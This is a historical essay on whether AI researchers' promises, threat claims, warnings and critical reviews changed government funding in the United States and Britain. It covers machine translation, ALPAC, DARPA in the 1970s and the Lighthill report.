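# How Researchers' Public Statements About Machine Intelligence Changed Government Research Funding

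## How do governments fund AI research, and what shows that a statement changed a budget?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to build machines that can do mental tasks such as understanding language, learning and solving problems. It took shape as a research field in the United States in the mid-1950s, and governments soon became its main funders. From the 1960s through the 1990s, most American money for AI came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a small agency of the Defense Department, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing. ARPA added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and became DARPA. The main British funder of university science in the 1970s was the Science Research Council (SRC).

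Over the same decades, AI researchers made many public statements about their machines. Some told governments that thinking machines were near, or that a rival country would build them first. Others warned that the machines were dangerous, and outside reviewers reported that the field had failed. The effect of these statements on funding is harder to establish than popular histories suggest. In those histories, bold claims attract money until disappointment drives it away and an "AI winter" follows, a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. (Historians dispute whether the 1970s had one.) The question also matters in practice, because researchers in AI safety, who work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, now speak often to the public and to ministers.

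There are good reasons to suspect that researchers' public statements affected funding more in AI than in most sciences. The historian Thomas Haigh lists several in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*. Early AI work was done in a handful of laboratories, needed large and expensive computers, and for decades produced little that a company could sell. The field therefore had to keep persuading a few rich sponsors that success was close.

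### Who decides

Governments allocate research money in stages. An agency plans its work and estimates the cost, a ministry or legislature approves a sum, and then somebody chooses the projects. In the United States, the agency sends its request through its department to the White House, which sends a budget to Congress.

Margaret Thatcher, then the minister for education and science, described how Britain funded research in evidence to the House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology (1971). Parliament voted the money. A panel of scientists and industrialists advised the minister on how to divide the science budget among the research councils, and she then paid each council a sum that the Treasury had agreed. Each council chose its own projects. Ministers had a legal power to direct the councils, but as far as Thatcher knew, nobody had ever used it. A minister alarmed or excited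 by a statement about AI therefore had no easy way to act on it. According to a memorandum from Thatcher's department, the science budget's real growth fell from around 12% a year in 1966–67 to just over 4% by 1971, so British scientists were already competing harder for money before anyone reviewed AI.

ARPA's chain of approval was much shorter. Its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which opened in 1962, paid for most early American AI research. A programme manager usually needed approval only from the head of the office and the director of the agency. Robert Taylor, who led the office in the 1960s, remembered that a manager with a good idea had "two people to convince". IPTO's managers, many of them academics on two-year tours, relied on their own judgement rather than peer review, in which other specialists judge an application. They gave block grants and multi-year contracts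 to teams at a few universities, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The National Science Foundation, the civilian agency, used peer review, mostly funded individuals and had to consider how its grants were spread across the country.

Project MAC, for example, was an MIT effort on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. It received $25 million in total from 1963 to 1970, according to the National Research Council. Roughly a third of an annual budget of $2.3 million went to AI, with few specific objectives. J.C.R. Licklider, IPTO's first director, had taught at MIT before he funded the project. He later returned to MIT to run it, then went back to IPTO for a second term. Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, calls the arrangement a little too cozy by modern standards, but also thinks ARPA's early computing results were spectacular. This concentration of money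 in a few places lasted until the mid-1980s, when DARPA had to start awarding even basic research contracts by competition, according to a separate National Academies report.

The SRC worked through committees. It had between 11 and 16 members and four specialist boards, and computing science came under the Engineering Board. Christopher Strachey, a British computer scientist, sat on its Computing Science Committee from 1965 to 1968, refereeing grant applications and visiting research teams, according to the Bodleian Libraries' catalogue of his papers, *Science Research Council (S.R.C.) Computing Science Committee*. AI fitted this structure badly because it had mathematical, engineering and biological sides. The opening pages of the SRC's *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) list the Engineering and Science boards among the council's sources of specialist advice on the field. British councils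 still work in broadly this way. At the Science and Technology Facilities Council, which funds physics and astronomy, at least two reviewers normally assess a proposal before a panel considers it, according to STFC's *Review and assessment of proposals*.

The science journalist Bernard Dixon complained in *Research cash*, a 1971 article for the Spectator, that the committees consisted entirely of currently successful scientists and that applicants had no open way to appeal. The committees also had far less money to give. The SRC's grants for all its subjects totalled £7.9 million in 1965–66, according to Hansard (1977), the record of Parliament. That was about $22 million at the exchange rate of the time, less than Project MAC alone received over its first seven years.

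These differences probably affected which statements could influence funding. At ARPA, a claim about thinking machines had to convince only two or three people, and could do so in a private conversation. Those people often came from the field and already half believed the claim. At the SRC, it had to convince scientists from neighbouring subjects who wanted the same money and so had more reason to welcome a sceptical review.

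### Announced, appropriated and spent

A government announces a sum when a minister or agency head says what a programme will cost, often over many years. It appropriates money when the legislature approves it, usually a year at a time. It spends money when laboratories receive and use it. The three figures can differ a great deal, and writers who want a story to sound large tend to quote the announced figure.

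Take DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. In 1983 the agency committed $1 billion to it over a planned ten years. The National Research Council gives federal spending on AI research with and without the programme, and the difference is $49 million in 1984, $115 million in 1988 and $435 million over those five years. That is a lot of money, but it is well under half of the headline figure. (The programme also paid for chips and computer hardware, some of which may fall outside a count of AI research.)

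Agencies can also drop planned funding before it enters a budget. In 1971 IPTO's director, Lawrence Roberts, committed $3 million a year for five years to speech understanding, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He intended a second five years to follow, but DARPA never funded them. Someone who had expected that money would remember a cut, even though the original contract ran its full term.

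It also matters whether funding was new money, meaning money added to a budget, or was moved from other research. In June 1970 the SRC adopted a policy of "selectivity and concentration", which gave favoured departments more money at the expense of the others. Researchers in a field that gained under such a policy could claim success even if the country was spending no more on science.

Inflation can make a cash increase in funding a cut in real terms. The SRC's total grants rose 32% in cash, from £18.9 million in 1972–73 to £25.0 million in 1975–76, though the later figure is provisional and the council changed its record-keeping in between. According to a Treasury answer in Hansard, the purchasing power of a 1971 pound was 93p in 1972 and 59p in 1975. In 1971 money, the grants fell 16%, from about £17.6 million to £14.8 million. A British field whose grants kept pace with the SRC's total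 would therefore have lost about a sixth of its purchasing power in three years, even if nobody had criticised it.

### Four kinds of statement

A **promise** is a public claim that AI will soon be able to do something valuable, made by people who want the work funded. They usually address it to a funding agency or the public that agency answers to. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, told a meeting of operations researchers with close military ties that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), a history of American AI from 1956 to 1996, treats such promises as commitments that a speaker can keep or break, so a researcher who breaks enough of them loses the standing to make more.

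A **rival-threat claim** is a public claim that another country will gain a decisive lead in AI unless one's own government pays for research. Researchers make it too, but they aim it at legislators, generals and industrialists, who may care little about AI but a great deal about the rival. Garvey points out that it has much in common with a promise. When Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, warned Americans in the early 1980s about a Japanese computing project, he was still saying that AI would work, but now with Japan as the country that would benefit.

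A **danger warning** is a public claim that AI itself may cause serious harm. It can come from people inside or well outside the field, and is usually addressed to the public or the head of a government. In 1964 a group called the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution petitioned President Johnson about "cybernation", then a term for computers combined with automation. Later that year Johnson set up a national inquiry into technology and employment. A warning could in principle lead a frightened government either to cut AI research or to fund research on making AI safer.

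An **adverse review** is an assessment, commissioned by a funder, that finds a field's results do not justify its support. Such a review is hard to use as evidence that a statement changed a budget, because funders tend to order reviews of work they already doubt. The SRC was worried that British AI research was not delivering before it commissioned the critical survey known as the Lighthill report, according to the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025).

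### Testing for cause

That a statement came first and the money changed afterwards is weak evidence. Four checks make it stronger or weaker:

1. Did the statement come before the decision?
2. Do the decision's own papers, or the people who took part, cite it?
3. Did comparable fields or accounts move the same way without it?
4. Do other causes, such as a general budget cut, explain the change?

Timing is the easiest evidence to check, and it mostly helps rule out statements as causes. The relevant date is when officials decided, which may be months before they announced anything. They may even have decided before an adverse review took place. In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) found from Lighthill's own papers that the SRC had steered the apparently independent report early on.

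Documents written at the time are better evidence than memories, but officials write them to get something approved. IPTO justified Project MAC to the military as work on command and control, though Licklider's aims were much broader. A budget request that cites a foreign threat may show only that its author expected the threat to persuade somebody. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the money would not have been granted without the threat.

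The check that popular accounts most often omit is a comparison with funding for the wider field. Suppose a government spends £10 million a year on AI, a critical report appears, and the next year it spends £8 million, a fall of 20%. Suppose also that funding for all computing research fell 15% over the same period. If AI funding had fallen at that rate, it would have been £8.5 million, so the report is needed to explain at most about 5 points of the 20-point fall. Even that £500,000 difference might have another cause, since in a small field the end of one large contract could account for it.

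This calculation assumes that AI funding would otherwise have moved with funding for the rest of computing. If AI funding had been growing much faster than the rest before the report, the report's effect may have been larger than 5 points. The effect may also have been larger if the report put officials off computing in general, because it would then have reduced the comparison group's funding too. A good comparison therefore needs several years of figures from before the statement. These are hard to find for the early decades because much of DARPA's early AI money was included in larger programmes such as Project MAC.

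To show that a statement changed a budget, a historian also has to check what else was affecting the funders. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department's basic research to work of direct use to the military. The law covered every science the Pentagon paid for, so a historian who blames broken promises for cuts to American AI funding in the early 1970s has to separate their effect from the law's. Sometimes this is impossible, and the historian can say only that both may have contributed.

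### What people remember

Two biases make statements seem to have influenced budgets more than they did. One comes from the choice of cases. Researchers have made many bold claims about AI, but most preceded no visible change in any budget, and nobody writes histories of those. People remember the cases where a striking statement and a sharp change in funding came close together, and some of those pairings would occur by chance.

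The choice of institutions has a similar effect. In *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh argues that any slowdown at DARPA in the 1970s most affected a few famous laboratories, whose members were also the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches. Meanwhile, membership in the Association for Computing Machinery's AI interest group grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. A field can gain members while its biggest laboratories lose funding, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

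The other bias is in what participants say about their own influence. People who campaigned for a programme like to think that the campaign worked. When an interviewer asked Feigenbaum in 2007 whether the book he co-wrote about Japan had helped to start Strategic Computing, he answered that it had "a huge influence". He may have been right, but his claim needs support from someone who had less at stake.

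People can also exaggerate funding cuts when they recall them. Garvey quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who recalled that ARPA felt duped by the promises of the 1960s and cut researchers' contracts of $2 million a year "to almost nothing". The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much" after 1969, although the agency began to demand more reports and more tangible results. Both accounts could be true if individual contracts shrank sharply while total funding held up. But the council relied largely on published work and interviews with the heads of AI laboratories, and it noted that few histories of the field had used the funding agencies' records.

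## Did early promises win American money, and did their failure lose it?

Machine translation, the use of computers to translate text from one language into another, was the first American field to go from public promises to an adverse review. The mathematician Warren Weaver started it with a memorandum in 1949, and by June 1952 there was enough interest for a conference at MIT. Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Duncan Harkin of the Defense Department said there that he believed his department, and probably other agencies, would fund projects. So at least one official was open to funding the field before anyone had shown the public a working system.

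### Two hundred and fifty words of Russian

Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, went to the conference as a sceptic and came away convinced. He had been Eisenhower's interpreter during the war and had worked for the forerunner of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). His friend Thomas Watson of IBM agreed to collaborate.

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's New York headquarters, the partners showed reporters a computer translating Russian sentences into English. The operator knew no Russian. In a front-page New York Times story, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) wrote that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store.

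*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a system with six rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings. Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The program read a word's code, looked for a matching code on a neighbouring word or ending, and used the result to pick one of the two equivalents and to keep or reverse the word order. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* could mean "angle" or "coal", and the program printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*.

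This worked because the team had chosen the sentences. None contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. Most were about organic chemistry, and the rules could have handled other chemistry sentences with the same pattern. The team had written special dictionary entries and codes for the remaining sentences, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", and reporters preferred these.

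Dostert forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might be translating important kinds of text in several languages. He also said that 100 rules would be enough to govern 20,000 words. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a special translating machine within three to five years. Dostert qualified his forecast by calling the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and by saying that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But IBM's press release included the three-to-five-year forecast for translation, and newspapers copied it word for word. Other translation researchers were dismissive and disliked seeing research conducted through newspapers. Hutchins writes that they were nowhere near ready to demonstrate anything themselves.

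### Did the demonstration bring in the money?

Dostert wanted the demonstration to attract funds, and Hutchins concludes that it did. But Georgetown received no official support until June 1956, almost two and a half years later, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) made a grant. The money actually came from the CIA, whose director, Allen Dulles, was a good friend of Dostert's.

At the time, Soviet interest seemed to have prompted the grant. Soviet researchers had read about the New York demonstration, and by early 1956 they had their own prototype, which followed the Georgetown design in many respects. So the promise may have won American money partly by creating a Soviet rival, whose progress gave American officials a reason to pay.

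The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) has the best record of the spending. It lists $19.8 million of government support for machine translation research over roughly a decade, with $11.9 million from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA. The grants listed for Georgetown come to about $1.7 million, or 9% of the total, though the military figures do not name the recipients. The University of Pennsylvania received nearly $1.4 million and Harvard nearly $1.3 million, although neither staged a public demonstration like Dostert's.

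Perhaps the publicity helped the whole field, including researchers who disapproved of it. Hutchins thinks sponsors were more generous and less questioning afterwards than they should have been. But the agencies badly wanted to know what Soviet scientists were doing, and might have paid for machine translation anyway. The record doesn't show how much each of these mattered, but it suggests that Dostert's friendships helped Georgetown get its own grant at least as much as his forecasts did.

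### The ALPAC report

In October 1963 the NSF's director, acting for his own agency, the Defense Department and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for an advisory committee on the subject. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, first met in April 1964. It produced *Language and Machines*, usually called the ALPAC report.

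The committee defined machine translation as translation without human editing, and found that nobody had achieved it for general scientific text. In one test it cited, people who read unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower and scored 29% lower on comprehension than people who read human translations. Human editors could correct the output, but editing used up the savings. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $33 from outside translators. The government's own Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per thousand English words, and science editors generally ranked its work higher.

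The committee also doubted there was a problem to solve. The research service had 4,000 translators under contract but used about 300 in an average month, and the entire government spent only about $13 million a year on translation. The committee was "puzzled" that anyone would spend heavily to mechanise such a small and badly paid trade.

Popular accounts have the money stopping at this point. The committee's own figures show a different order of events. Air Force support reached $1.5 million in the 1959 fiscal year and then fell to $561,000 by 1962, two years before the committee met. The CIA support listed for Georgetown ran only to March 1963. The later years looked like this, in thousands of dollars, with the NSF's grants added up by date of award:

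| Fiscal year (to June) | Air Force | Army and Navy | NSF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 927 | 275 | 700 | 1,902 |
| 1962 | 561 | 185 | 1,060 | 1,806 |
| 1963 | 600 | 305 | 1,212 | 2,117 |
| 1964 | 2,045 | 380 | 1,707 | 4,132 |
| 1965 | 680 | 325 | 538 | 1,543 |

The total fell 63% between 1964 and 1965. The 1965 fiscal year ended almost two months before Pierce submitted the report and more than a year before the Academy published it, so the published findings cannot explain that fall. The agencies may have held back new awards while they waited for advice. Or the 1964 figure may have been unusually high because it included a few large awards meant to last more than a year.

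Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, wrote that sponsors had been losing faith and cutting funds for four or five years. That fits the Air Force's figures up to 1963 much better than the NSF's, which were still rising in 1964.

The report probably made a recovery much harder. Nelson found that by early 1967 only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects. Titus (1967) wrote that bad publicity from the report had left the field's future uncertain. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that American funding "dried up" after the report. An account on the website of Pangeanic, a translation company, describes the report's impact as exaggerated in some respects, since research did not stop suddenly in 1966 and continued at Wayne State University, among other places. The committee's count ends in 1965, so it does not measure the later decline.

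Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. This was more than the government had been spending on machine translation in an average year, so the committee had not asked for less money overall. A senior Academy committee had asked Pierce for the figure because it feared that officials who read only the report would end support for linguistics too. But the senior committee did not weigh his proposal against the NSF's other programmes, so nobody had promised to pay for it.

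Dostert's promise was broken, and the 1954 demonstration gave critics an unfair standard for judging later work. The committee printed the neat sentences from 1954 beside garbled output from the 1960s and invited readers to compare them. Hutchins calls this comparison a mistake because the 1954 system was a showcase built for a few chosen sentences.

Still, the main argument was about cost and need, and it would have been just as strong if Dostert had said nothing in 1954. R. Ross Macdonald, who by then directed the Georgetown project, admitted to Nelson that exaggerated claims had turned many people against the field. He then predicted "freely usable" machine translation within four to five years.

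### "Machines that think"

In a talk to operations researchers, published in 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, about thirty years late. They also said that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create", and that in a "visible future" these machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. In 1960 Simon said that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in an organisation.

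The mathematician Richard Bellman objected within months. He wrote in the same journal that the predictions were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell answered that responsible scientists had a duty to alert the world to what was coming. They wanted to "induce some intellectual leaders in our society" to concern themselves with developments that Simon and Newell thought were only a decade away.

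Garvey, who quotes this exchange, concludes that the predictions led the new agency ARPA to pay attention to AI and to begin funding Simon, Newell and other pioneers at unprecedented levels. The reply shows that Simon and Newell hoped to influence powerful people, but not that they succeeded, and Garvey quotes no ARPA official who mentions the predictions.

The dates fit his claim poorly. ARPA opened in 1958, but its computing office, IPTO, did not open until 1962. According to the National Research Council, the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research continued to provide most of the funding at Carnegie, where Simon and Newell were based, between those years, and the amounts were modest. Both had been supporting the work there before the predictions. Simon had consulted for the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up by the Air Force, since 1951, and Air Force money had paid for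 almost all of the Logic Theorist, his and Newell's first famous program.

The distribution of the money is also hard to reconcile with Garvey's account. Most of ARPA's early AI spending went to MIT and Stanford, and Carnegie was "not initially in the same league", as Haigh puts it in Communications of the ACM. If the predictions had persuaded ARPA, we would expect the two men who made them to be among the first to benefit. Newell seems to have been surprised by the funding, recalling in 1984 that the ARPA effort "had not been in our wildest imaginings". But researchers at MIT also made bold forecasts, so promises in general may have helped.

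Cold War spending and personal ties explain more of the American funding than early promises do. Military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research money in the 1950s, and they paid for most American computing, including much that was unrelated to machine intelligence. Licklider, who chose IPTO's first projects, argued that AI was a key to advanced military command and control systems.

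John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started their AI project in 1957 through a spoken agreement with Jerome Wiesner, who ran a military-funded laboratory at MIT. They asked for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return agreed to supervise some of the laboratory's graduate students. When IPTO opened, it could fund a group that was already at work, at a university IPTO's director knew well.

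A weaker version of Garvey's claim may be true. Years of confident talk probably made it easier for Licklider and his superiors to believe that AI deserved a share of the money. But that money was already going into computing, and nothing in the record suggests that ARPA would have ignored AI if Simon and Newell had been more careful.

The Navy's publicity for the perceptron is even weaker evidence that promises won money, because the Navy was already funding the laboratory of its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, when it presented the perceptron to the press in July 1958. The perceptron was an early neural network, a system that learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Newspapers reported that it was expected one day to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

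### Tighter terms after 1969

For most of the 1960s, ARPA's AI researchers could work with little thought for immediate uses. That began to change in 1969, partly because Lawrence Roberts, the new head of ARPA's IPTO, turned the office's AI work into a formal programme with its own budget line. This made the spending easier for the Pentagon, the White House and Congress to see and question.

The Mansfield Amendment became law in the same year. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, dates it to 1973 and describes it as a restriction on ARPA. The National Research Council identifies it as part of the defence authorisation act for 1970, Public Law 91-121 of 19 November 1969. The 1973 date cannot be right, because the 91st Congress, which passed that act, ended in January 1971. The act covered spending for the whole Defense Department, and the amendment required research to have a "direct and apparent"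 relationship to a specific military function. Congress relaxed the wording a year later, so that a potential relationship was enough.

The pressure continued after the strict wording was gone. Roberts and his successors had to justify AI projects by their usefulness to the military, and some members of Congress asked why the Pentagon was paying for programs that played chess and checkers. Simon and Newell had made chess a public test of their field, which was awkward to explain to a committee interested in weapons.

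Some of the Defense Department's basic computing research moved to the NSF because of the law. American computer science therefore did not always lose as much money as the Pentagon cut, though the cuts could still hurt a laboratory that had depended on ARPA contracts.

George Heilmeier, an engineer who had managed research at the electronics company RCA, became DARPA's director in 1975. He expected anyone proposing a project to answer a set of plain questions, usually given as six, although versions of the list differ:

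1. What are you trying to do?
2. How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?
4. If it succeeds, what difference will it make?
5. What will it cost, and how long will it take?
6. What tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it is working?

These are reasonable requirements for an engineering project, but they were hard to meet for researchers used to large grants for studying intelligence in general. They also made vague promises much less useful, because researchers now had to say in advance how DARPA could tell whether a promise had come true.

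Over this period the basic-research share of IPTO's money fell from about 60% to about 40%. If the office's total had stayed level, spending on basic research would have fallen by a third and spending on applied work would have grown by half. Some of the change may have been relabeling, because officials had much freedom in what they called applied. DARPA's whole budget also fell in constant dollars between 1970 and 1976, so AI could have lost purchasing power in those years even if nobody at the agency had been disappointed in it.

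### A promise kept, and a programme ended

The speech understanding programme is the best test of whether AI researchers lost funding because of broken promises, because it had written targets. Roberts first wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, led the Academy committee that had advised against the project. According to Roberts, Pierce thought it was impossible to make a computer understand speech.

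After five years and about $15 million, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the targets and may have beaten them. But nobody had settled at the start exactly how to test the systems, and the results caused a dispute. Some researchers, including managers at DARPA, believed the programme had failed. Licklider thought it had met its main objectives but had not produced a "conspicuously good demonstrable device", and that meeting the objectives "wasn't enough to save it". DARPA did not fund the second five years that Roberts had planned.

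If Licklider was right, the researchers kept their promise and still lost their funding. They had lowered expectations in advance, as critics of hype usually recommend, but this did not protect them. Officials may have judged the systems less by the agreed targets than by their own hopes for a machine that would be useful to soldiers. Or the agency, which was shrinking, may have had to stop something. The National Research Council describes the controversy but does not settle why the money stopped. When DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, its managers and researchers agreed on the tests beforehand.

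### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, gave the best-known account of how promises led to cuts. He recalled that researchers had been much too optimistic in their first proposals to ARPA and had delivered far less than they offered. They felt they could not promise less the next time, "so they promised more".

The process Moravec describes is plausible. A researcher who lowers the goal when asking for a renewal is admitting that the last grant was a disappointment, and a competitor may be willing to promise the original goal. But the opposite happened in the speech programme, the only case from the period with a clear record of its targets. Moravec's account also comes from a history of AI published in 1993, so he was recalling contracts that other people had negotiated about twenty years earlier.

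Inflation may partly explain why he remembered drastic cuts although the National Research Council found that DARPA's AI money for the three main universities did not fall much. American consumer prices rose by nearly half between 1970 and 1976. A laboratory whose funding stayed level in dollars would have lost about a third of its purchasing power, and its members would have felt that as a cut.

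Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, rejects the idea of a general AI winter. His main evidence is that membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's interest group for AI, nearly tripled in the years that popular histories treat as the worst. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so the growth of computing alone does not explain SIGART's rise. By 1978 one in eleven of the association's members belonged to SIGART. Haigh also finds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

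These membership figures are good evidence against one version of the AI winter story, in which people lost interest in AI and left. They are much weaker evidence about funding. Joining an interest group costs little, and members could be students, company programmers or academics in other fields who wanted to read the bulletin. ARPA's spending in the 1960s probably paid for some of the newcomers' training, and because a doctorate takes years, membership could keep rising for some time after funding had started to fall.

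The growth in SIGART's membership may even have made money feel scarcer. If total funding had stayed level from 1973 to 1978 while the number of people seeking it grew as fast as SIGART, funding per person would have dropped by almost two-thirds. Most members probably never applied to DARPA, so the actual drop would be smaller.

The evidence so far supports a narrower conclusion than Moravec or the popular histories draw. In the 1970s DARPA attached more conditions to its money, moved much of it towards applied work and ended at least one large programme, which hurt some well-known laboratories. Disappointment with AI's promises probably made their funding easier to cut, but the Mansfield Amendment and DARPA's shrinking budget would have put them under pressure anyway.

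## Did the Lighthill report cut British AI research?

In the early 1970s, Britain's two main AI groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex, and the Science Research Council (SRC) was the field's main funder. The Edinburgh laboratory, the more important of the two, was in trouble before anyone asked the mathematician James Lighthill for his opinion of the field. Popular histories nonetheless blame his negative review, which the SRC published in 1973, for a collapse of AI research in Britain, and sometimes for cuts in America too.

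### Donald Michie's laboratory

Donald Michie worked as a code-breaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and came to believe that people could build machines that think and learn. In 1963, as a reader in surgical science at Edinburgh, he set up a small research group in a flat. By 1966 it had become the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, according to *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) by Jim Howe, who worked there and later ran the department that replaced it.

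A large SRC grant helped establish the department. Michie persuaded the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, both at Cambridge, to join him. Longuet-Higgins had become interested in how the brain stores information. Michie wanted to find principles for building intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted to use computers to study the mind.

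The laboratory produced a programming language, POP-2, that British AI researchers used for years. By 1973 it also had a robot, FREDDY II, that could pick parts out of a heap and assemble them. But its founders got on badly. Gregory, who had handled much of the routine administration, left for Bristol in 1970. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that the others then fell out over who should take on this work, and that competition for computer time made the dispute worse. The university split the department into several small ones, grouped in a school under a steering committee, but the quarrels continued.

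Michie's laboratory was also unpopular with its neighbours. In a 1982 study that Agar quotes, James Fleck blames its "surfeit of publicity", its concentration of talent and its members' doing far more research than teaching. Fleck also describes Michie's "rather swashbuckling style" of running large projects. Michie's public claims from the time of the report were mild compared with those of Simon and Newell. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, a 1973 article in *Nature*, he wrote that the subject was "here to stay" and that its goal was a systematic theory of intelligent processes. He also told the SRC that the work could bring "considerable economic benefit to the country".

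Michie also wanted a PDP-10, an expensive American computer. The big American laboratories used it, and their programs would not run on British machines. He admitted it was an "embarrassing situation" for Britain to have to import one, and proposed that the country start developing AI software for its own computers. According to Bushell, Sussex was pressing for American hardware too, and the SRC was worried about the cost.

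### The commission

Brian Flowers, the physicist who chaired the SRC, wrote to Lighthill on 20 September 1971. Lighthill held Isaac Newton's old chair of mathematics at Cambridge, was famous for his work on fluids, and had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre. He had no background in AI. Agar found an estimate of Lighthill's expenses, which came to £491.40 for 39 full days of work at £12.60 a day.

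Lighthill submitted his report in 1972. The SRC published a version early the next year with a long reply and three shorter comments, all in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). All specific comments on British research were removed before publication, so the public text has no verdict on Michie's laboratory. Michie had seen more than the public did, because a contact had sent him the first 35 pages of Flowers's submission to the council. He had written a rebuttal by August 1972.

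The SRC may have had several reasons for wanting the review. Lighthill said that applications for AI grants were increasing and came from so many disciplines that the council needed a general view. Howe thinks the SRC was reacting to the quarrels at Edinburgh. Bushell also cites doubts about results and the cost of computers.

Agar claims only that the SRC gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, makes the stronger claim that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory. He quotes no document that states this motive, and the only work he cites in the passage is Agar's article.

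Some circumstantial evidence supports Haigh. In February 1972 Lighthill wrote to Alan Cook, a professor who was about to leave Edinburgh for Cambridge. Agar thinks Cook could have briefed Lighthill unusually frankly because he was leaving. Lighthill also thanked Michael Swann, who ran Edinburgh University, for his help. Flowers later planned a seven-person group, which he would chair, that included Lighthill and two of the scientists who wrote replies but nobody from Edinburgh.

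On the other hand, the council printed Michie's objections alongside the report, which it had little reason to do if it only wanted a pretext. Lighthill also needed little steering. Agar mainly argues that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Anyone who knew this could have guessed that he would see little value in robots that stacked toy blocks, so the choice of reviewer may have mattered more than anything Flowers told him. There is good evidence that Flowers steered Lighthill, but Haigh's claim about the motive remains an inference.

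### A, B and C

Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was "advanced automation", the attempt to replace people with machines in particular tasks such as reading handwriting, translating documents or assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system. Researchers built models of memory, vision or language and compared them with the results of experiments on people and animals.

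Category B, the "bridge" between them, consisted mainly of building robots. Lighthill used "robot" broadly to mean any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, so a chess program counted as one.

Lighthill approved of category A, automation, and category C, modelling the brain. Both had clear aims, but they had little in common. Automation researchers had more to learn from engineers than from brain scientists, while people modelling the brain had more to learn from biologists and psychologists than from engineers. AI was therefore a single field only if category B connected the two, and Lighthill thought that B's main justification was what it contributed to them. He concluded that it had contributed too little to justify treating AI as one subject.

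Lighthill drew his evidence mostly from research results. Programs needed a great deal of computer time to tell simple objects apart against a plain background. Engineers had struggled to give a robot the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like an experienced amateur at an English county club. General-purpose problem-solving programs had always done badly on real problems.

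Lighthill also found disappointments in A and C, but he thought them normal for science. He wrote that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and cited the ALPAC report's conclusions on machine translation. Meanwhile, conventional engineering had produced a system for landing aircraft that was safer than a human pilot. Inspectors certified it only after the makers convinced them it would fail less than once in ten million landings.

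Lighthill added a postscript praising a program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, that could discuss a table of simulated coloured blocks in English and move them when told to. But he noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for a slow conversation about a very small world.

### Combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general reason for the failures, the "combinatorial explosion". As a program acquires more facts, the number of ways to combine them grows much faster than the number of facts.

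Suppose a program has 20 facts and must find the 5 that together solve a problem. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 facts from 20, and a computer that checks a million combinations a second can check them all in about 0.02 seconds. If the program has 200 facts, there are about 2.5 billion ways to choose 5, and checking them all takes 42 minutes. Ten times as many facts make the search about 160,000 times as long. If the solution needs 10 of the 200 facts, the same computer takes about 700 years.

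A program with n choices at each of r steps has n^r possible paths, so faster computers help less than one might expect. With 10 choices at each step, a computer 1,000 times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time.

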